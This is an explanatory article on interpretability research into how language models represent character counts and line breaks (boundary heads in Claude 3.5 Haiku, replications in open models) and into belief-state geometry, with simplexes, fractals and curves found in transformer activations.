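A flat circle is enough to show how this works. Suppose that the model puts the number $n$ at an angle of $2n$ degrees, so that the numbers up to 150 cover 300° and no two share a position:

$$p(n) = (\cos 2n°,\ \sin 2n°)$$

The current token holds $p(i)$ for its count $i$, and the newline holds $p(w)$ for the width $w$. The head's matrices rotate the count forward by an offset of $o$ characters, which gives $p(i+o)$. The attention score is the dot product of the two points:

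$$p(i+o)\cdot p(w) = \cos\big(2(i+o-w)°\big)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when exactly $o$ characters remain ($w - i = o$). With an offset of 5, the head attends most strongly to the newline when five characters remain. The same matrices work for every width because the score depends only on $w - i$.

On a single number line, the query is a multiple of $i$ and the key is a multiple of $w$, so the score is a multiple of $i \times w$.

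| Count | Width | Characters remaining | Score on the circle (offset 5) | Score on a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 0.34 | 500 |
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 1.00 | 2,250 |
| 49 | 50 | 1 | 0.99 | 2,450 |
| 45 | 100 | 55 | −0.17 | 4,500 |
| 95 | 100 | 5 | 1.00 | 9,500 |

With a straight-line representation, the product of character position and line width is higher for a token in the middle of a 100-character line than for one at the very end of a 50-character line. Because the product keeps growing with either number, no single threshold can identify the end of the line for both widths.

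This argument rules out a number line alone, but not one with an added coordinate that always equals 1. With that coordinate, the head can compute the dot product of $(i, 1)$ and $(1, -w)$, which is $i - w$ and so depends only on the number of characters remaining. But this score rises steadily as the line fills up, so no offset could make it peak at a particular distance from the end.

A number line also has a resolution problem, which adding a constant doesn't fix. To keep 42 and 43 distinguishable despite noise, neighbouring numbers must be some minimum distance apart, so the point for 150 must be at least 150 times that distance from zero. Transformers have difficulty working with activations of such different lengths. They also rescale activations to a similar length before each layer processes them, which preserves differences in direction much better than differences in length.

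The flat circle keeps all its points at the same length, but it has poor resolution too. With neighbours only 2° apart, the score barely changes from one character to the next. More dimensions let a curve bend more sharply and put neighbours further apart. For instance, we could add a second circle on which each character takes 10°. A count four characters from the peak scores 0.99 on the first circle but only 0.77 on the second. A head can rotate each circle by a different angle, which moves every point along the combined curve by the same number of characters.

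Claude 3.5 Haiku's curve is close to a combination of sines and cosines. Sets of sines and cosines account for at most 10 per cent less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which capture the most variance possible for their number. But sines and cosines can't account for how the features' ranges widen along the line, which gives larger counts less resolution than small ones.

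### Several heads with different offsets

A single boundary head can't determine how many characters remain. On the flat circle with an offset of 5, its score is the same with one character left as with nine, because a cosine falls off equally on both sides of its peak. A second head with an offset of 15 would score 0.88 with one character left and 0.98 with nine, so the two heads together can distinguish the two cases.

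Several layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku contain boundary heads, usually about three per layer, and each head has a different offset. A single head would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. The researchers measured where each head in one layer changes its output most.

| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output varies most |
|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0 to 10, and 15 to 20 |
| Head 1 | 10 to 20 |
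| Head 2 | 5 to 15 |

Each head's output moves back and forth almost along a line. The sum of the three outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, with the numbers of remaining characters spaced evenly along it. Two components hold 92 per cent of the variance in this representation, far fewer than the character count needs, probably because the range is much shorter. After finding the first boundary head, the group correctly predicted that producing the curve would require others.

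They then repeated both interventions on these two dimensions. As before, removing the dimensions made the predictions much worse mainly where a newline came next. In the aluminum passage, replacing the real number of remaining characters with a different one changed the probability of a newline. The model therefore uses the result of the comparison as well as the count that goes into it.

The boundary heads' outputs activate features about a third of the way through the model. These features also resemble boundary cells in the brain, which fire when an animal is at a particular distance from a wall.

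### Does the next word fit?

The features for the approaching boundary respond the same way whatever word comes next. Later layers contain break predictors, which are active only if the next token is too long for the space left, and break suppressors, which are active when it just fits. In the aluminum passage, a break predictor had more influence on the output than any other feature. It made a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Its two largest inputs were a boundary feature and a feature that promotes the word "aluminum".

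To find the geometry behind these features, the researchers averaged activations from about 90 per cent of the way through the model. They took one average for each number of characters remaining in the line, from 1 to 15, and one for each length of the next token, also from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages curve only moderately and lie in subspaces almost at right angles to each other.

With this arrangement, the decision takes only a single weighted sum with a threshold. If the horizontal axis is the characters remaining, $r$, and the vertical axis is the length of the next word, $\ell$, the line should break when the point is above the diagonal $\ell = r$, that is, when $\ell > r$. The aluminum passage is at (8, 10), above the diagonal, so a newline is correct. A five-character continuation would be at (8, 5), below the diagonal, so it would fit. No rotation is necessary because both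 numbers are now at the same token.

If the model represented the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word along the same direction, it would have only their sum to use. Eight characters remaining and a ten-character word could then look the same as ten remaining and an eight-character word, although only the first case needs a newline.

The researchers tested the separating plane from the averages on individual activations from real text, where it predicted newlines with an AUC of 0.91. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen place where a newline belongs scores higher than a randomly chosen place where it doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of the errors come from using only three dimensions. Others occur when the model guesses the next word wrong, because the researchers labelled each activation with the word that actually followed.

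The explanation based on the plane is less complete than the one based on boundary heads. A model could in principle add up the probabilities of all the words too long for the line and assign the total to the newline. The researchers tested this by removing the newlines from a passage and comparing the model's predictions at the same point with and without them. The two distributions were quite different, so Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't simply transfer probability this way. The researchers did not work out what the model does when several next words of different lengths are plausible, or when the next word consists of several tokens.

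### How the count gets there

The character count comes mainly from attention heads in the first two layers, whose outputs affect it four times as much as those of the MLPs. The heads can read each token's length from its embedding, the list of numbers with which the token starts out. The average embeddings for each token length from 1 to 14 characters lie roughly on a circle with an extra ripple.

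Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple counter that needs only one head. By default, the head puts all its attention on the last newline. Each token since then takes away a small share $\alpha$. The newline contributes nothing to the output, and every other token contributes a vector in a fixed direction $v$, scaled by its number of characters $c_t$:

$$\text{output} = \alpha\,(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_j)\,v$$

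With $\alpha = 0.04$ and tokens of 4, 6 and 3 characters, the output is $0.04 \times (4 + 6 + 3)v = 0.52v$. The counter's attention is used up after $1/\alpha = 25$ tokens, and its output lies on a straight line.

The real heads use a cruder version of this method, with each head covering a different part of the line. At first, a head attends only to the newline. After a few tokens, it spreads its attention over the tokens just before the current one. Where it attends gives a rough estimate of the number of tokens so far. Multiplying that number by the average token length, about four characters, converts the estimate to characters. The head then adjusts it if the tokens it attends to are unusually long or short.

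One head in the first layer, for example, attends to the newline for about four tokens, while favouring character counts of 5 to 20 and suppressing counts of 30 to 80. Once the head no longer attends to the newline, the line probably has at least eight tokens, so the head favours a count of around 40. It shifts this estimate down to between 10 and 35 if the tokens it attends to have fewer than four characters, and above 40 if they have five or more. When the head attends only partly to the newline, it blends the estimates from the two stages.

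Each head in the first layer writes almost along a single line in activation space. But the heads shift attention from the newline to other tokens at different points, so different heads contribute most of the change as the count increases. The sum of their outputs therefore changes direction and traces a curve. The heads in the second layer use this first estimate of the count along with the token lengths, and their outputs are already curved.

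The researchers decoded a count from the heads' outputs alone, with an $R^2$ of 0.93 for five heads in the first layer and 0.97 for eleven heads across the first two layers. That 0.04 increase cuts the squared error by more than half, which is useful for breaking lines.

The model seems to measure line width in a similar way, by counting the characters between one newline and the next. It uses partly different heads, probably because a head can't treat the last newline in the same way when the current token is a newline. The researchers did not determine how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It could use the longest line so far, which would be a sensible estimate of the limit because no line should exceed it, or an average that gives more weight to recent lines. These methods would give different results after a single overlong line, or in a document whose width changes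 partway through, but the researchers did not study such cases. They also did not determine how the model handles uncertainty about its count, or exceptions such as links and footnote commands, whose characters may not count towards the visible width.

### The "@@" illusion

If we understand how the heads count, we should also be able to predict when they will fail. The researchers looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text, including git diffs, the files programmers use to show changes in code. Git diffs use "@@" as a delimiter, and the text to be measured can begin after it. In these files, some heads that usually attend from one newline to the previous one attended to the "@@" instead.

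The group then inserted "@@" into the aluminum passage, where it has no such purpose, and kept the line length the same. The heads split their attention between the real newline and the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the newline as it had.

Any strange insertion might confuse a model, so the researchers tried 180 pairs of characters in the same two positions. Most lowered the probability of a newline somewhat but left it as the top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction badly, and most of those were delimiters or came from code, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Pairs that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

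The effect also appeared when the researchers explicitly asked the model to compare two lengths. A line containing "@@" could seem shorter than it was, unless the text after the "@@" was longer than the other line. We would expect this if the model started counting at the delimiter.

The illusion is useful evidence because it comes from editing the text, not the activations, so it can't be an artefact of an unnatural patch. It is stronger evidence for where the counting heads attend than for the curve's shape. Code delimiters could also make a newline less likely for other reasons, such as marking the passage as no longer ordinary prose. The correlation with attention makes this less likely to be the whole explanation but doesn't rule it out.

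### Line breaking in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights, so they have looked for the same curves in models whose weights are public. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a newline in the right place. They also trained linear probes at every layer to predict the character count, then ran PCA on the average activations at the layer where the probe did best.

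| Model | Newlines predicted | Best layer for the probe | $R^2$ there | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (all Gemma-3 sizes) | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all GPT-2 sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

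Most of these models represent the count along a smooth curve, with its values in order. The main exception, GPT-2, is also the worst at breaking lines. GPT-2 XL predicts 20 per cent of the newlines, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicts 64 per cent, so size doesn't explain the difference. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that the training data matter more, since a model can learn to wrap lines only from text that contains wrapped lines.

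The probe scores are a poor guide to how well a model performs the task. Pythia-160m scores slightly higher than Pythia-410m but predicts little more than half as many newlines. The larger model may be better at a later step, such as comparing the count with the width. Gemma-3-4B belongs to a family that breaks lines well, yet its probe score is closer to GPT-2's.

Probes on the open models never did best in the first two layers, where Claude 3.5 Haiku already has an accurate count. The open models' curves are also simpler. Their first three components usually hold about as much of the variance as six do in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the next three show a less consistent pattern.

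Part of the second difference could come from the test, because Sinii and Balagansky used a single line width while the Anthropic group used 28. The web version, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), reports that the curve in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B completes one turn in about 155 positions, close to the line width of 150. The turn might have a fixed length in these models, or it might vary with the line width. A test with several widths could distinguish the two. The rotation was steady in Llama, where 99 per cent of the steps went in the same direction, but not in GPT-2, where 58 per cent did.

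Sinii and Balagansky did not look for boundary heads or intervene on the count, so their work reproduces the curve but not the mechanism. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, come closer to testing the rotation, although they studied bracket depth, indentation, table positions and the size of numbers instead of line length. For each attention head in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, they measured the distances between the average activations for different values, before and after multiplying by $W_Q$. Their twist score is

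$$\text{twist} = 1 - \text{corr}(d_{\text{before}},\, d_{\text{after}})$$

which is zero if the head preserves the relative distances and higher if it rearranges the points. They also checked whether the values stayed in order along the main direction afterwards.

For indentation, the highest twist score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the two Gemma models. The heads that twisted most in Qwen3-4B kept the indentation values in order. For numbers, Qwen3-4B also scored high, at 0.72, but its heads scrambled the order, so a head that rearranges values does not necessarily rotate them usefully. Even the heads that preserved order have not been shown to be boundary heads, because Bassi and Tomar followed only one quantity through each head and did not test whether it lined up with a second.

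Their clearest one-dimensional shape is also weaker evidence for an ordered curve than it sounds. One component accounted for over 90 per cent of the variance between bracket depths, but in Gemma-2-2B the average activations for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, with depth 0 far from the rest. A single outlier can produce such a high percentage without any ordered curve. Their ablations measured the damage to probes, not to the models' outputs, so the results don't show that the models use these shapes.

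*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari) provides causal evidence from a small transformer trained to break lines at one fixed width. The curve for the count appeared during an abrupt change in training, at the same time as accurate line breaks. Removing the count's subspace had no effect early in training but became increasingly harmful as the curve formed. Because the width never varied, the model didn't have to infer it, so this result applies to the counting and not to the comparison of two curves.

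The best causal evidence for a full-sized open model comes from *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026). Todd, Haklay and colleagues tried to improve Llama-3.1-8B's line breaking by correcting its curve. They trained a small set of added weights to move the average activation for each count towards its place on an ideal helix, without ever rewarding the model for predicting a newline. They then tested the model on text wrapped at widths of up to 300 characters and measured how far its line breaks were from the right place.

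| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Average error |
|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 characters |
| Trained only on the shape of the count | 7.3 characters |
| Trained to predict the newlines | 4.6 characters |

Training on the shape alone produced about two thirds of the improvement that ordinary training did. Most of the gap was in passages with one to three earlier lines. With five or more earlier lines, the two trained versions were within about 0.4 characters of each other.

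When Todd and colleagues copied the sharpened helix from a trained model into the original one, they did not recover the improvement in line breaks. The same happened with month arithmetic, where training on the number circles raised accuracy from 36 to 73 per cent, but copying only the improved circles into the original model raised it to just 37. These results don't support the explanation that a cleaner helix improves line breaks by giving later layers a more accurate count. Training towards the shape must also have changed something outside the targeted dimensions, and the better line breaks depend at least partly on that change.

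## What shape do a model's beliefs about hidden states take?

The number of characters in a line is a fact about the text, so a model that counts correctly can be certain of it. Much of what helps with prediction is less certain. In a diary that records only whether people carried umbrellas, the entries depend on the weather, but a reader has to infer the weather from them and may never be sure of it. To predict the next entry well, the reader needs a probability for each kind of weather.

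A belief state is the full set of probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of a process, given the tokens so far. For simple artificial processes, theory predicts how the belief states lie relative to one another, and small transformers trained on these processes match the prediction closely. The shape is a flat triangle, or its equivalent in more dimensions. It is much less clear whether language models represent ordinary text this way.

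### Updating a belief one token at a time

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a process with a set of hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. For example, suppose the hidden state is the weather, which is either rainy or dry and stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9. Each day's diary entry is one token, U for umbrellas or N for none, and it matches the weather (U if rainy, N if dry) with probability 0.8.

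Before the first entry, the observer's belief is (0.5, 0.5). If the entry is U, the observer multiplies each probability by the chance of a U in that weather, which gives (0.4, 0.1). Rescaling these numbers to add up to one gives (0.8, 0.2). But the weather may change overnight, so the probability of rain the next day is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the belief becomes (0.74, 0.26).

A single formula covers both steps. Let $T^{(x)}$ be a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row, the next one is

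$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}, \qquad T^{(U)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08\\ 0.02 & 0.18\end{pmatrix}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing $x$ next, so the same calculation supplies the prediction. After one U, the chance of another is 0.64.

The order of the tokens matters. The probability of rain is 0.43 after U then N, but 0.57 after N then U. Once the observer has the belief, though, the observer no longer needs the tokens, because any two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for every possible continuation.

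### Triangles and fractals

With two states, one probability determines the belief, so all beliefs lie on a line segment. With three, the probabilities must be at least zero and add up to one, which leaves two free numbers and confines the beliefs to a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, the centre represents complete ignorance, and each edge contains the beliefs that rule out one state. For $n$ states, the shape is called a simplex and has $n-1$ dimensions.

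A simplex is flat, so a straight line between two beliefs stays within it. The midpoint between two corners represents the belief that those two states are equally likely. On the weekday circle, the midpoint between two days lies off the curve, and uncertainty about the day seems to move activations towards the centre.

An observer can't reach every point in the simplex. Suppose the diary is right 95 per cent of the time. From the second entry on, the probability of rain is always between 0.65 and 0.90 after a U and between 0.10 and 0.35 after an N, which leaves a gap between 0.35 and 0.65. Each range also has a gap within it. After a U, the probability is above 0.88 if the previous entry was also U and below 0.83 if it was N. Earlier entries split the ranges further, producing a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. If the diary is right only 80 per cent of the time, the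 ranges for U and N overlap and the gaps disappear.

When the beliefs lie in a triangle, each token maps the whole set of beliefs to a smaller, distorted copy of itself. With three tokens there are three copies, each containing three smaller ones. This prediction is unusually demanding because a network is unlikely to produce such an intricate pattern by accident.

### Finding the triangle in a transformer

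*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested the prediction on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step, Mess3 stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85. The researchers trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next token, without showing it the hidden states.

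They then computed the correct belief $b$ for every possible input and used linear regression to predict it from the final activation $a$:

$$b \approx Wa + c$$

The predicted points formed the fractal in fine detail. The pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually as the network's predictions improved.

Regression from 64 dimensions to a triangle might produce a good picture from almost any data, so the researchers ran two controls. In the first, they fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the inputs, and the points for the other 80 per cent still formed the fractal. In the second, they shuffled the beliefs so that each activation was paired with the wrong belief, and the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

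In Mess3, each belief about the states corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities, so the triangle might represent only the network's prediction for the next token. The group therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Suppose an observer knows that the process has just emitted the first random bit. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first one was, but the third depends on both. An observer who kept only the next-token probabilities would lose the value of the first bit, which is needed to predict the third.

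This process has 36 distinct belief states, and the transformer represented those states differently even though many share a next-token prediction. Distances between its representations matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network therefore holds information about the whole future, although it was trained only to predict the next token.

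The researchers recovered these beliefs only when they combined the activations from all the layers, and the final layer represented the beliefs poorly. This makes sense because the final layer has to produce only the next token, so it can drop distinctions that matter later. Earlier layers need to keep those distinctions because attention at later positions can read from those layers.

These networks modeled processes with at most five hidden states and three tokens, and the researchers knew each process in advance. They didn't intervene on the activations, so the result shows that the beliefs are present but not that the networks use them. The linear form isn't inevitable either, since Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit process perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly.

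### Bayes' rule with attention

Bayes' rule works through the tokens in order, and each update starts from the result of the last. A transformer processes all positions in parallel, and an attention head can only add up contributions from earlier tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what the best available sum would be. It starts with the belief before any tokens and adds a separate correction for each token $z_s$:

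$$\Pr(S) + \sum_{s}\big[\Pr(S \mid z_s) - \Pr(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is the current hidden state. Each correction is the change that one token would make if it were the only evidence. In the weather example with a diary that is right 80 per cent of the time, a U from the latest day adds 0.24 to the probability of rain. This correction shrinks to 0.8 times its size with each day that passes, because the weather may have changed since.

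| Entries so far | Exact probability of rain | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| U, N | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| U, U | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| U, U, U | 0.86 | 1.09 |

The sum is accurate when the evidence is mixed but overshoots when the tokens agree, and after three umbrellas it is no longer a valid probability.

In one-layer transformers trained on Mess3, Piotrowski and colleagues found that attention computes this kind of sum. The head's output for each token points towards one corner of the triangle. The head's attention to a token $n$ places back hardly depends on which tokens are involved and falls off roughly as $(1-3x)^n$, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other states. With $x = 0.15$, the weights for one, two and three places back are in the proportions 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17. The activations after attention form a different fractal from the one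 that exact beliefs would form. The MLP then stretches some regions and compresses others so that the points match the exact beliefs.

The theory also predicts that one head won't be enough if $x$ is greater than one third, which makes $1-3x$ negative. The process then tends to leave its state, so a token that is evidence for a state now is evidence against it one step later, and for it again the step after that. The corrections have to alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. As predicted, one-head networks represented the beliefs incompletely and made worse predictions. Two-head networks recovered the full pattern because their heads wrote in opposite directions.

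This account of the mechanism is fuller than the regression could give, because the researchers derived the attention pattern and the directions from the process itself. But the formula fits best when the tokens are only moderately informative, and they have no equation for what the MLP does.

### Separate beliefs about separate things

A text has many hidden properties at once, such as its topic, its language and its author's mood, and each one multiplies the number of joint states. Five properties with three states each have 243 joint states, so the simplex of beliefs over them has 242 dimensions. A realistic number of properties would need far more dimensions than any residual stream has.

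If the properties are independent, the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities. A model can therefore use far fewer dimensions by keeping five separate triangles, each with two dimensions. This factored representation needs 10 dimensions and loses no information.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which form transformers learn by running five such processes side by side and merging their outputs into one of 432 tokens. The data did not indicate that each token had five parts. Accounting for 95 per cent of the variance in the activations took about 100 dimensions at the start of training and 11 by the end, close to the 10 that the factored form requires by this measure and far from the joint form's 135. The five parts lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The result was similar in a network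 with 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint form.

The researchers then added noise by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are noise, so the beliefs about the five parts become correlated and the factored form loses information. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and improved their predictions, but with 20 per cent noise they stayed close to the factored form. Transformers therefore seem biased towards the factored form, even when it makes their predictions somewhat less accurate.

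Real hidden causes also influence one another. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of processes in which each takes the other's output as its input. They proved that an observer who sees the whole exchange can keep a separate belief about each process, as long as the two beliefs start out independent. Transformers trained on the exchange represented the two beliefs in separate subspaces, and linear probes recovered them with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the belief about one process with a belief from a different sequence, the model's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to those the new belief implied. This intervention, a causal test that the original Mess3 study lacked, didn't work for every process the researchers tried.

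Factoring becomes impossible if the observer sees only one side of the exchange. In one example, hiding one process's tokens raised the number of dimensions needed for exact beliefs from 8 to about 22. The trained networks also used more dimensions, averaging 27 instead of 16. A model that sees only part of a conversation may therefore need a more complicated representation than one that sees all of it.

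### The same shapes in pretrained models

All of these networks learned from the process they were tested on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead tested six open language models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on long prompts of letters generated by HMMs. The models had to infer the process from the prompt alone. The researchers used 40 processes from four families and invented three of those families for the study, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

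The models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. For two of the four families, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did, so the models must represent something beyond the next token.

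The researchers also replaced the belief at the last ten positions with one from another sequence. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the models made the predictions implied by the new belief, with about the same accuracy as the unedited models. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. But every belief includes the next-token prediction itself, and the researchers couldn't establish whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions.

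Other results suggest that the models' beliefs are approximate. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five tokens. Probes also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each token depended on at most the previous one, so some of the high scores reflect recent tokens rather than a belief built up over a long history. The researchers also chose processes that the models could predict well. Even so, the study is good evidence that the simplex isn't confined to networks trained on a single toy process.

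### A curve of beliefs about a mean

The hidden quantity in *The Shape of Beliefs* is a number rather than one of a few states. The Goodfire researchers gave Llama 3.2 a comma-separated list of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the bell curve, although the prompt never stated its mean or spread.

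The researchers collected activations at the commas for means from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation held at 100. The averaged activations formed a smooth, strongly curved line. Varying the standard deviation at a fixed mean gave another curve, roughly at right angles to the first.

The curve and the flat simplex are compatible because they describe different sets of beliefs. After hundreds of numbers, an observer is nearly certain of the mean. In a simplex with a corner for every possible mean, these near-certain beliefs would all lie close to corners, and the measured curve passes through those corners in order. Beliefs split between two distant means would lie away from the curve.

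The model's predictions become temporarily less certain when the evidence changes. After 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, the researchers switched to a mean of 700. The mean of the model's predictions soon followed, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. An observer who assumed a single, unchanging bell curve would average all the numbers so far, and after 300 new ones would still estimate the mean at 392. The model discounts old evidence much faster, as an observer should if the hidden state can change. When the researchers switched back and forth several times, the model adapted more quickly to each new switch.

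### Reading a whole curve with linear field probes

An ordinary linear probe reads one number from an activation. A belief about a mean assigns a probability to every possible mean, so it is a function and not a single number. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, call such a function a feature field and introduce linear field probing to read it. The method gives every value $\mu$ its own probe direction $\Psi(\mu)$ and takes the dot product with the activation $x$:

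$$f(x,\mu) = x\cdot\Psi(\mu)$$

The probe directions form a shape of their own. Yocum and colleagues proved that this shape determines exactly which functions of $\mu$ one can read linearly from the activations.

The Goodfire team trained probes for nine means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. The probes identified the right mean 87 per cent of the time in the first layer and 99 per cent in the last. Probes for neighbouring means pointed in similar directions, unlike probes for unrelated categories such as cats and horses. The team could also estimate a missing probe from its neighbours. A probe trained to tell 300 from 350 also worked for nearby pairs but failed for distant ones, so no single direction represents the mean over the whole range.

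The probe directions need not follow the curve of the activations, just as a straight probe could read the character count from a twisting curve. Moving an activation along a probe direction can therefore change the probe's output while moving the activation off its curve.

The team steered activations in the last layer to move the mean of the model's predictions from 300 to 500. They first went halfway along the straight line between the average activations for 300 and 700. If this midpoint averaged the two sets of probabilities, the predictions would have two humps and a standard deviation of 224. If it averaged their logarithms, the predictions would form a bell curve around 500 with the original standard deviation of 100. The straight path made the predictions much too wide, while following a curve through the average activations for intermediate means kept the standard deviation close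 to 100.

Adding the difference between two probe directions also widened the predictions. Following a smooth path through the intermediate probe directions worked better, but only for means between about 300 and 500. Following the curve through the activations was therefore more reliable than using the probe directions.

The mean and the spread don't separate as neatly as the independent processes in the toy networks. Adding a shift along the curve for the mean to a shift along the curve for the spread gave predictions that didn't match the actual average activations for combinations of the two. A model can thus have a separate curve for each quantity without representing their combinations as a sum of shifts along those curves.

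### Looking for simplexes in ordinary text

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for simplexes in Gemma-2-9B's activations on natural language from the web, rather than on numbers or random letters. Levinson grouped the atoms of a sparse autoencoder by direction, fitted a simplex to each group's activity, and selected the 13 groups that looked most like triangles or tetrahedra.

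A set of separate features can also look like a triangle, so Levinson tested whether a point's position in the simplex predicts the next token better than any single atom does. It did in 5 of the 13 groups, for points near the corners, points in the interior, or both, but in none of the three random groups that had passed the same selection.

Levinson tested steering on only one of the five groups, because the labels for the other four groups' corners were too unreliable to score the results. The tested group's corners seemed to stand for text in the first, second and third person, although a second language model could not reliably recognize the second-person corner. Steering towards a corner scored 0.42 for producing the expected kind of text, not far above the best random group's 0.36.

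Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. The regression on Mess3 was convincing because the researchers could calculate the correct belief for every input and compare it with the activations. For a passage of ordinary prose, nobody knows what the hidden states are or what probabilities an ideal reader would assign to them.

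## Why do these shapes form?

For an artificial process such as Mess3, researchers can calculate the shape of the beliefs before they train a network. Nobody can do that for ordinary text, so the circle of months and the curve of years need another explanation. The shapes may reflect regularities in the training text, where January appears near February more often than near July. They may also form because a model has to keep many values distinct in few dimensions and in a form that later layers can use.

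Both explanations may be right, and they share much of their mathematics. But the model probably uses a shape that formed because it was useful, while a shape copied from the text may play no part in any calculation.

### A circle from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle of months from word counts alone. They started with word embeddings, an older kind of model that gives each word one fixed list of numbers and has no further layers. Such a model learns only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ within 16 words of each other, and $P_i$ is how common word $i$ is, the score for the pair is

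$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

The score is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if more often. Training a word embedding roughly amounts to finding the eigenvectors of this matrix with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that is only rescaled when multiplied by the matrix, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A word's coordinates are its entries in these eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

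Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. The score for a pair of months depended almost entirely on the interval between them, so January and March scored about the same as June and August. They call this translation symmetry. It makes the months' part of the matrix of scores circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of every circulant matrix are sines and cosines.

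In an invented example with the four seasons, each season scores 1 with itself, 0.4 with each neighbour and 0.1 with the opposite season.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Autumn | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Two eigenvectors, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), have an eigenvalue of 0.9. They are a cosine and a sine sampled every quarter turn, and together they place the seasons in order at the corners of a square. A third, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of 0.3 and moves spring and autumn up and summer and winter down, which bends the loop into a saddle shape. The fourth gives all the seasons the same value, so PCA removes it when it subtracts the average.

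Twelve months have more eigenvectors, but the pattern is the same. If $x$ is the time of year, running from −1 to 1, a month's coordinates are proportional to

$$a_1\cos \pi x,\quad a_1\sin \pi x,\quad a_2\cos 2\pi x,\quad a_2\sin 2\pi x,\quad \dots$$

The first pair goes round once a year and gives the circle. The second goes round twice and gives the ripple. In Wikipedia, the scores fall off roughly exponentially as the interval grows, and for that case the group derived the amplitudes:

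$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

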